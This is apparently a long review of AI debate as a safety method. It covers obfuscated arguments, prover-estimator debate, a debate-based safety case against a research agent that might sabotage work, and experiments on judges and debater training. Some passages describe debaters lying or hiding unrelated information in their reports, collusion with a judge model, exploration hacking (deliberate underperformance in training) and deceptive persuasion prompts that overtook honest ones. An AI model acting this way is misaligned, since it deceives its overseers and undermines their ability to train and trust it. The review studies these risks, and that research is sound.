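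Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those two statements is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. It could name 23 and 89 if the number were 2,047, but with RSA-2048 it has to guess which range to dispute at every split, so the judge ends up checking a tiny range that almost certainly contains no factor.

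Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could probably persuade the judge that its proof was much easier to check. They were more worried by physics questions, such as one about icebergs, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats, without needing to know which subclaims are false.

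If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a sound argument of that length. Honest arguments in these debates were long, and two had reached about 30 points with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point to favour the honest side.

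The complexity result doesn't help, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only the conclusions they have enough power to verify. That leaves out much of what experts know from experience and could not justify to a layperson step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

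Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making errors harder to hide. One debater writes out its complete argument in enough detail that a very patient person could check all of it. Its opponent names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An opponent that can predict human judgement finds the error by reading the steps in order. A debater that claimed RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a check of every possible divisor, which no computer could finish.

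The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, so a rater would see just as few sentences from a long contract as from a short one.

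A second version of the method allows for disagreement among human raters. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study because of a flaw in its methods. The model must state what share of raters would agree that the flaw exists, such as three quarters. If the opponent objects, raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

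In this version the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in human judgement can change the final answer. A "constant" number of ratings can still be large. Even with K at 1, the formula in the published protocol gives millions of ratings for one disputed step, although proofs of this kind seldom try to keep such numbers low.

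The guarantee assumes that a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this assumption often fails. A model may reach its answer through short reasoning that only another model could follow, while the version people could check is too long to produce. The guarantee also requires the debaters to predict human judgements very accurately, and the theory offers no way to correct those judgements if they are wrong.

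### Estimating instead of searching

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single path, but the opponent no longer has to locate the error. A prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and an estimator states how probable each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. The prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

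Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Under the 2018 rules, the opponent would have to attack one, and nine times out of ten it would choose a true one. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, which is probably true, and the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick one level down, the estimate is off by about 0.01. A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument therefore gains almost nothing from it.

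Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can secure a positive score against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average score low, even if the argument is obfuscated. The number of subclaims per round has to stay small because each extra one multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by more than eight.

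Stability means that small errors in the evidence have small effects on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

and a low ρ means a robust argument. Take the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study changes with a probability of 1/4 and the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error is enough and ρ is 50. Mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer should check those parts instead.

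A true claim with no stable argument loses because the method can't distinguish it from a false one, which is safe but not useful. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover's. Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

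*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. The opponent can either show that an argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. The guarantee then holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

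The drawback is that most debates miss the lie. The opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level, so with ρ at 4 and five levels, a debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a liar. Checking everything would take far more work, since 99 subclaims at each of five levels make about 9.5 billion endpoints. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, so the restriction to robust arguments is not just a weakness of one design.

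### A safety case built on debate

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends out something like a research paper, after which the operators reset the datacentre.

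The case's four main claims are that training has made the agent good at the debate game, that an agent good at the game is mostly honest, that it stays mostly honest in use, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. Prover-estimator debate was the intended game, though a better one could replace it. The claims depend on mathematical proofs and on the following premises.

| Premise | Concerns | How it could fail |
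| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth on research questions | Reward signal | Some knowledge comes only from experience, or a term changes meaning between subclaims |
| Most of the relevant questions have stable arguments | Reward signal | The method gives no answer |
| People judge the final points without large systematic errors | Reward signal | Judges share a bias |
| The model that stands in for human judges predicts them well | Reward signal | It misrepresents them, perhaps in collusion with the agent |
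| Training can reach the best strategy in a realistic time | Effect of training | The agents settle on a worse one |
| The agents do not hold back during training | Effect of training | They avoid strategies that they don't want training to reinforce |
| Continued training keeps the agent honest in use | Effect of training | Its behaviour changes faster than the updates correct it |
| Sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows | Setting | Separate runs coordinate, or a few actions are enough |

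Tests with human and model judges are relevant to the reward signal because they measure whether debate leads to correct verdicts. Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear. Carro and colleagues' model judge mostly favoured the same side whichever models were arguing, which suggests that the worry applies to model judges too, although the questions it judged had no official answers. A shared bias will not average out over training the way random mistakes should.

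A debate can reach the correct verdict and still let a debater convey something unrelated to the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this problem in the version of doubly-efficient debate in which debaters report probabilities. The judge accepts a report that is close enough to the truth, so a debater can adjust its reports within that margin to carry the unrelated information and still win. The amount it conveys can grow with every round. Buhl and colleagues have a similar concern about research papers that contain only true statements but mislead the reader.

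Irving and colleagues described one way self-play could go wrong. Both agents become honest, they forget how to spot lies because there are none to spot, and then lying becomes a winning strategy again. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long texts. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of reaching the honest equilibrium. The proofs show that a good equilibrium exists, but this experiment suggests that ordinary training may not find it.

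Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately holds back during training, the most likely obstacle. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries, so a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments will not learn to use them. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to underperform in this way on AI research or biosecurity tasks. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or watched only their actions could detect them, as could adding noise to their parameters. These models had been trained to use fairly simple strategies, so a model that developed its own could be harder to detect. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing exploration when they had enough information about their training.

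The argument needs both groups of premises. If the judge has a bias, an agent that explores every strategy will learn to exploit it. If the reward is perfect but the agent holds back, a high score is weak evidence of what it will do later. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee full exploration.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues include training and monitoring during use, but their safety case covers only settings where a few errors are tolerable. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, retraining the agent afterwards would be too late.

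## Whether more persuasive debaters lead a judge to the truth

Irving and colleagues claimed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honest debaters should gain more than dishonest ones as both improve. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They made the debaters more persuasive without using the right answers, and the judge's verdicts became more accurate. If this held generally, a developer could train models towards the truth on questions that nobody has answered yet. But the questions in the study were about stories that the judge could not read, and later experiments suggest that this explains much of the result.

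### Early tests with human debaters

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, using short passages copied from the story as evidence. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They had only the story in one condition, the story and the copied passages in another, and the passages and both arguments in a third. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the passages but no arguments.

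Those arguments did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. One writer argued that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the other that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters. Both quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Across all questions, judges were right 74.8% of the time with the passages alone and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant.

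Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got the first clearly positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at misleading judges. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant did so. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right only 74%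 of the time.

Each judge also stated a probability p for the right answer at the end and received the score

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Human debates averaged −0.89, but GPT-4's debates averaged −1.20, so by this measure judges would have done better to skip them. They were usually right, but the cost of confident mistakes and extra rounds outweighed the benefit.

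Hiding the story may explain why this study succeeded where the two earlier ones failed. But the study also used experienced debaters and let judges ask questions and decide when to stop, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the story.

### How Khan and colleagues strengthened the debaters

Khan and colleagues again hid the story from the judge but used models as debaters. Two copies of a model defended rival answers over three rounds, speaking simultaneously for at most 150 words at a time. In consultancy, one model had up to 300 words per speech, so that the judge read about as much as in a debate.

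In the main experiment, Khan and colleagues kept the debaters' parameters fixed and used best-of-N equally on both sides to make the speeches more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, wrote 16 candidates for each speech. A second model, which could not see the story, read each candidate alongside a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The debater used the candidate that this model rated most likely to win. In a published example, the model gave one candidate a 99.98% chance of winning and another 95.4%.

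The other method was critique and refinement. A critic that could read the story suggested improvements, a model chose the most helpful critique, and the debater rewrote its speech. This worked less well than best-of-N. Critics could also suggest changes that a debater with the wrong answer could not make, and such debaters then conceded more often.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with the most persuasive debaters. People who had no transcript answered a separate set of questions.

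| Judge | No transcript | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% accuracy when it could read the story. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between answering without help and reading the story. Human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their verdicts. When they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Letting them ask questions made no difference to accuracy.

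### Elo ratings and judge accuracy

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, which were four models with different amounts of best-of-N or critique. They converted the results into Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The best-of-16 versions of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 had ratings of 141 and −60, averaged over several model judges. The 201-point difference corresponds to about a 76% chance that GPT-4-Turbo would win a debate between them.

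These ratings say nothing about truth, since every debater argued for both right and wrong answers. Khan and colleagues therefore also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is correct whenever the copy with the right answer wins, so the formula predicts

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

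where g is the rating for right answers minus the rating for wrong ones. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a g of about 200 points. If best-of-N had raised both ratings equally, the debaters would have become more persuasive and the judge no more accurate.

g grew with the overall rating, and judge accuracy on separate questions also rose for three different model judges. In consultancy, best-of-N helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out weak at defending wrong answers, so selection has more room to improve them. In a debate, the opponent improves at the same time and can produce the evidence that a dishonest consultant would leave out.

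The same pattern was weaker with human judges. They were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 (rated 79) or GPT-3.5 than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters, where their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But their accuracy was very similar with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though the two models' ratings were 139 points apart. People and models apparently find different things persuasive, so a rating from a model judge is only a rough guide to how a debater will affect people.

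### Verified quotations

Debaters marked quotations from the story with tags, and a program checked whether the quoted words appeared in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw which quotations had passed and was told to trust only those. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

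To test how much the check mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates with only arguments, only quotations, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged least accurately with arguments alone and most accurately with quotations alone. Adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations made its verdicts less accurate because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar pattern in people, who judged best when given copied passages without arguments. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey for Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

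Human judges' errors also came mainly from missing evidence. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Persuasiveness and accuracy may have risen together because stronger debaters gave the judge more real evidence. They used longer quotations, and a larger number of them passed the check. The model that selected speeches for best-of-N could see which quotations had passed, so it could favour speeches with real evidence. The story usually contains better evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a debater that gets better at finding evidence gains more when it defends the right answer. A judge who could not check quotations might instead reward debaters who confidently made up evidence.

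Rebuttal seems to have added little to judges' accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as accurately after one round, when neither debater had seen the other's speech, as after several. GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second round. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found that most of debate's advantage over consultancy appeared even when neither side answered the other. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments on mathematics, however, a further reply from the proposer helped a weakened judge, though not their usual one.

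A verified quotation is also limited as evidence, because it proves only that the words are in the story, not that the debater has understood them. In the alien ship example, both sides could quote the same genuine line, and no quotation could prove that bounty hunters never appear.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, as before, the judge could not see the article. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth added images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged. The table shows how debate compared with letting the judge answer directly, without an article or any help.

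| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here. Debate helped these two little or not at all when they could see everything the debaters saw. Even where debate did help, giving the judge the article worked better for every model.

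The link between persuasiveness and truth also weakened. More persuasive debaters led to higher accuracy when the article was hidden, but there was no clear trend on the other text questions, where both ratings and accuracy varied less. Choosing the best of four speeches seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. The debater picked the speech rather than the judge, so this was not an exact repeat of the earlier best-of-N method.

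Khan and colleagues had seen signs of this in their preliminary work. When GPT-4 debated and judged on ten standard benchmarks, debate did worse than the best single-model method on all but one, a test of common misconceptions. When Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 models, it did no better than when it answered alone.

Hidden information can explain both sets of results. Suppose a judge must decide whether the engineer in a story sabotaged the ship. Without the story, the judge can only guess, but one genuine quotation in which the engineer cuts a cable may settle the question. In a logic puzzle, the judge already has every premise, so the debaters can add only reasoning. This may help less, because judges who can follow the reasoning may not need it, and others may still choose the wrong side.

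The logic puzzles in the 2024 study give some support to the second half of this explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A better debater would not have helped much in those cases. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have had more practice answering questions than judging debates, and that training judges for the task would help.

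Hidden information does not fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy. Consultants can also quote the story, and debate did better on every type of task, including those with nothing hidden. This may be because nobody contradicts a consultant who defends the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged claims about Covid and the climate. Consultants who argued for the wrong verdict sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate gave more stable results.

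Debate kept some of this protection when the models chose their own answers. Kenton and colleagues compared consultants who defended the answer they thought right with debaters who did the same against an opponent. Judges caught wrong answers much more often in debate, but accepted right answers slightly less often. The consultants and debaters chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Catching wrong answers may matter more for training, since a judge who approves a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

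Later work mostly accepts the hidden-information explanation. Elasky and colleagues attribute debate's success on story questions to the evidence it brings to the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. Human judges in that study did benefit, and those who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain more, but the difference was not significant.

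### Evolving prompts for persuasion or for truth

Khan and colleagues did not compare selection for persuasiveness with selection for accuracy. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using a system called DebateQD. They conclude that competing to persuade produces reasoning skills that transfer better to new questions.

DebateQD changes the debaters' prompts but not the model. It starts with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Examples are "You use logical deduction to win debates", "You're god" and "You lie". Debaters given these prompts compete in debates about QuALITY stories before a judge that cannot read the stories. In each family, the method removes the worse half of the prompts, and a model writes new ones inspired by the rest. The exception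 is inept persuasion, which keeps the worst prompts as a check. After 20 generations, Reedi and colleagues test the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters fill all the roles.

The two goals use different Elo systems. Under persuasion, each prompt has its own rating, which rises when it wins debates, whether or not its answer is right. Under truth, two prompts form a team. They still defend opposite answers, but they share a rating T, which depends on how often the judge finds the right answer. Each question has a difficulty rating Q, and the predicted chance of a correct verdict is

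1 / (1 + 10^((Q − T)/400))

A team rated 500 should succeed on a question rated 400 about 64% of the time. The debater with the wrong answer now helps its team by losing, so it may gain from arguing badly.

The main measure is the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on the test questions. A large positive gap suggests that the prompts work mainly on the training questions. The table subtracts the truth gap from the persuasion gap, in percentage points, so a negative number means that persuasion generalized better.

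| Questions in each set | 7B | 32B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −13.94 | −1.81 | −9.70 |
| 5 | −7.44 | −1.92 | +3.73 |
| 10 | −5.83 | −2.41 | −3.04 |
| 100 | −0.59 | +1.61 | −3.18 |

Persuasion did better in ten of the twelve cases. But the headline difference of 13.94 points comes from the smallest model, with three training and three test questions. With 100 questions, the difference was between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and truth did better with the 32B model.

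### What a smaller gap means

The persuasion system would probably have had a smaller gap even if it had taught the debaters nothing. The truth system uses the right answers to select teams, so it partly selects those that were lucky on the training questions. The persuasion system never uses the right answers, so such luck has much less influence on which prompts it selects.

Coin tosses show the effect. Among 35 fair coins tossed three times each, about four will land heads every time. Those four have a "training accuracy" of 100%, but they will land heads on only about half of new tosses. Coins chosen by colour would show no average gap between the old tosses and the new ones, but they are no better at landing heads. With 100 tosses each, the best coin would land heads only about 60 times, so the gap would be much smaller. The differences in the table also shrink with more questions for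 two of the three models.

Accuracy on the test questions is therefore the better measure. Reedi and colleagues report that optimizing for persuasion often matched or exceeded optimizing for truth on this measure, which is interesting because optimizing for persuasion did not use the right answers. This is a weaker finding than better generalization, and with three or five questions it could easily be due to chance. Their confidence intervals appear to come from resampling the 15 selected entries rather than the questions, so they do not show how much the result depends on which three stories were in the test.

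Besides having different goals, the two conditions rated prompts differently, one singly and the other in pairs, and gave different instructions to the model that wrote new prompts. The experiment also did not show that the model had learned to reason better, since its parameters never changed. The prompts became longer and more detailed. In one run, those in the rationality family grew from about 10 words to more than 200.

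Reedi and colleagues also found that prompts with higher persuasion ratings led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.892 in a run with the 7B model and ten questions. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding, but the correlation includes prompts that the system had deliberately kept inept. Including very weak debaters can produce a high correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy are much less closely related among good debaters.

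In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. In published examples from the deception family, the prompts became longer instructions to claim unmatched expertise and insist that the experts agree, neither of which is relevant to what happens in a short story. The published prompts for the debaters and the judge don't mention any check on quotations, so the judge may have had little defence against such claims.

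One run is too little to show that deception wins in the long term, and the lead might have changed again. But it does show why a rise in accuracy early in training is weak evidence about what happens later. Debaters may first improve by finding better evidence, and then by exploiting the judge once better evidence is hard to find. Reedi and colleagues say persuasion should not be the only goal and suggest combining it with known right answers. That would be practical for stories with an answer key, but the earlier result was attractive because it did not need one.

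## Training debaters on transcripts and then to win

DebateQD rewrote the debaters' prompts without changing the model. A developer can also train the model, most obviously on debates that people or stronger models have already held. In supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts, the model learns to predict the next speech from the debate so far. This teaches it how debaters write, but not which of two possible speeches would have worked better. In a second stage, the model can practise against itself and learn from a judge's verdicts. Experiments so far suggest that imitation alone produces a fairly weak debater, and that transcripts may be more useful for training judges.

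### Two early attempts

As a side experiment to their work on persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to imitate human debaters. They fine-tuned it on 1,063 arguments made by the winning debaters in human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected at New York University. The stories being debated averaged about 7,000 tokens, too long for the 4,000-token limit on fine-tuning, so they cut each one to about 2,800 by keeping the passages around the debaters' quotations. When they tested the fine-tuned model on short magazine articles, its Elo rating was between those of ordinary GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, a smaller gain than they had hoped for.

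Khan and colleagues blame the length limit. The passages left after the cuts were ones people had already picked out as evidence, so the model practised arguing from good quotations but had little practice at finding them in a long story. Finding quotations may have been the most useful skill to learn, because choosing them poorly was the main reason honest debaters lost in the same study.

Putting transcripts in a model's prompt instead of training on them helped even less. Eight example debates raised Claude 2.1's rating slightly, but 32 lowered it below its rating with no examples. Best-of-8 worked much better than either.

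At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters with reinforcement learning. Earlier attempts at the company had run into trouble because models failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater made a single speech without seeing the other side's. Both debaters were the same version of Claude 2. The judge, which could not read the story, gave each answer a score, and a debater's reward was

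score of its own answer − score of the other answer

These scores are logits, so the difference between them is the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gave one answer 80% and the other 20%, the winning speech received log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the losing speech received −1.4.

The debaters improved, and best-of-N improved them further. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on 1,586 questions to predict the right answer from the speeches, and tested it on 500 others. A second judge had the same training but saw only the question and the two answers.

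| Training steps | Judge that read the speeches | Judge that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The speeches raised the judge's accuracy by 5.9 points at the start and 10.7 at the end. These figures average over debaters of all strengths, so the increase shows that the judge got better at reading debates. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between judge accuracy and the debaters' ratings, and he thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show one.

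Another possible reason is that the debaters quoted about the same amount of text throughout training. If debaters help a judge mainly by showing it more of a story it can't see, these debaters had not learned to show it more. Radhakrishnan did think the later versions chose better evidence, after reading about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them.

### Transcripts as a starting point

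Arnesen and colleagues used both stages. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that had a context window long enough for a whole story. They fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches: 564 from 97 human debates and 2,010 from 335 debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Each GPT-4 debate had six speeches, so the 2,010 include every speech from the losing side as well as the winning one. The team mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions and responses so that the model would not lose its ability to follow instructions.

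The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, also needed training. Before training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they defended the right answer only half the time. It was also overconfident, so a reward based on its confidence would have been unreliable. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, each labelled with a human judge's verdict and confidence. Although about 10% of those verdicts were wrong, training made the judge more accurate on transcripts it had not seen and brought its confidence much closer to its accuracy.

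The judge was therefore a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. Debate is meant for nearly the opposite situation, in which the judge is weaker than the models it supervises. The experiment can show whether debaters learn to share what they have read, but it provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can follow a stronger model's reasoning.

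### Learning from two speeches at the same point

After fine-tuning, the model debated copies of itself. Arnesen and colleagues marked one side of each debate as the target. On each of the target's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate split into two versions that both continued to the end. The opponent wrote one speech per turn in each version. This procedure, called branching rollouts, gives four complete transcripts and three pairs of speeches to compare when the target has two turns.

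A second speech appears in only one transcript, so its score is the judge's confidence in the target's side at the end of that transcript. A first speech appears in two, so its score is the average of the judge's final confidence in each. Suppose the target can open with speech A or speech B. The two debates that follow A end with the judge 90% and 50% confident in the target's side, and the two that follow B end at 55% and 45%. A therefore scores 0.70 and B scores 0.50.

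Ordinary DPO would record only that A was better than B. The modified version keeps the size of the difference by turning the two scores, C₀ and C₁, into a target preference:

P = σ( γ (C₀ − C₁) )

Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7 for debate. The model's own preference, Q, is the σ expression from ordinary DPO, which compares how much more probable each speech has become since this training began. The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy between the two preferences,

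− P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q)

which is smallest when Q equals P. A small additional term raises the probability of the better speech directly.

| Pair in the invented case | Scores | Target P | Change in relative probability that reaches the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening speeches A and B | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.80 | about 16 times |
| Second speeches after A | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.94 | about 270 times |
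| Second speeches after B | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.67 | about 4 times |

The last column, calculated with β = 0.5 as in the experiment, gives the factor by which training must raise the probability of the better speech relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. Small changes in each token's probability can produce these large factors, because a speech contains well over a hundred tokens and the changes multiply. Ordinary DPO would set P to 1 for all three pairs and keep widening every gap. That makes little sense for the last pair, whose ten-point difference could easily come from how the opponent happened to reply.

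Keeping the size of the difference helped. Arnesen and colleagues tried several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Rewards based on the logarithm of the confidence and the logarithm of the odds beat ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively. Both lost narrowly to the plain confidence, which the researchers chose in the end. With the log-odds reward, moving a judge from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than moving it from 50% to 90%, so some of the training goes into debates that the speaker has already won.

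Each of 1,252 questions produced three pairs for each side, for a total of 7,512. The model was trained on these pairs, then debated again to produce another 7,512. The final version was trained on both sets, starting again from the fine-tuned model. The debaters' rewards never depended on which answer was right.

### What practice added to imitation

Arnesen and colleagues held a tournament between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The model trained only on transcripts won 31% of its debates, while the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of the debates between the two.

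The 31% figure shows that imitation left a lot of room for improvement, but not that the model learned little from the transcripts. All its opponents had started with the same training and then practised winning, so a model trained only to imitate the transcripts was bound to come near the bottom. The tournament did not include Llama 3 without any debate training, so it did not measure how much the transcripts themselves contributed.

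The judge was also four percentage points more accurate on 433 new questions with the fully trained debaters than with the transcript-only model (p < 10⁻⁶). This gain is small, about 17 questions, but Radhakrishnan had found no clear gain. Arnesen and colleagues then sorted the questions by difficulty. They let the transcript-only model choose which answer to defend and called a question easy if it chose correctly, which it did 66% of the time. Better debaters improved the judge's accuracy on both easy and hard questions.

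Consultants went through similar training, with no opponent. The judge accepted the consultant's answer only 36% of the time at first and about half the time after training, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. Accuracy had fallen in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Part of that decline may therefore have come from the judge being too ready to agree, a weakness that Arnesen and colleagues had trained out of their own judge.

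### Where the nine points come from

Averaged over all checkpoints, debate led to nine points more judge accuracy than single consultancy. The two intermediate baselines divide this difference into steps.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
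| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

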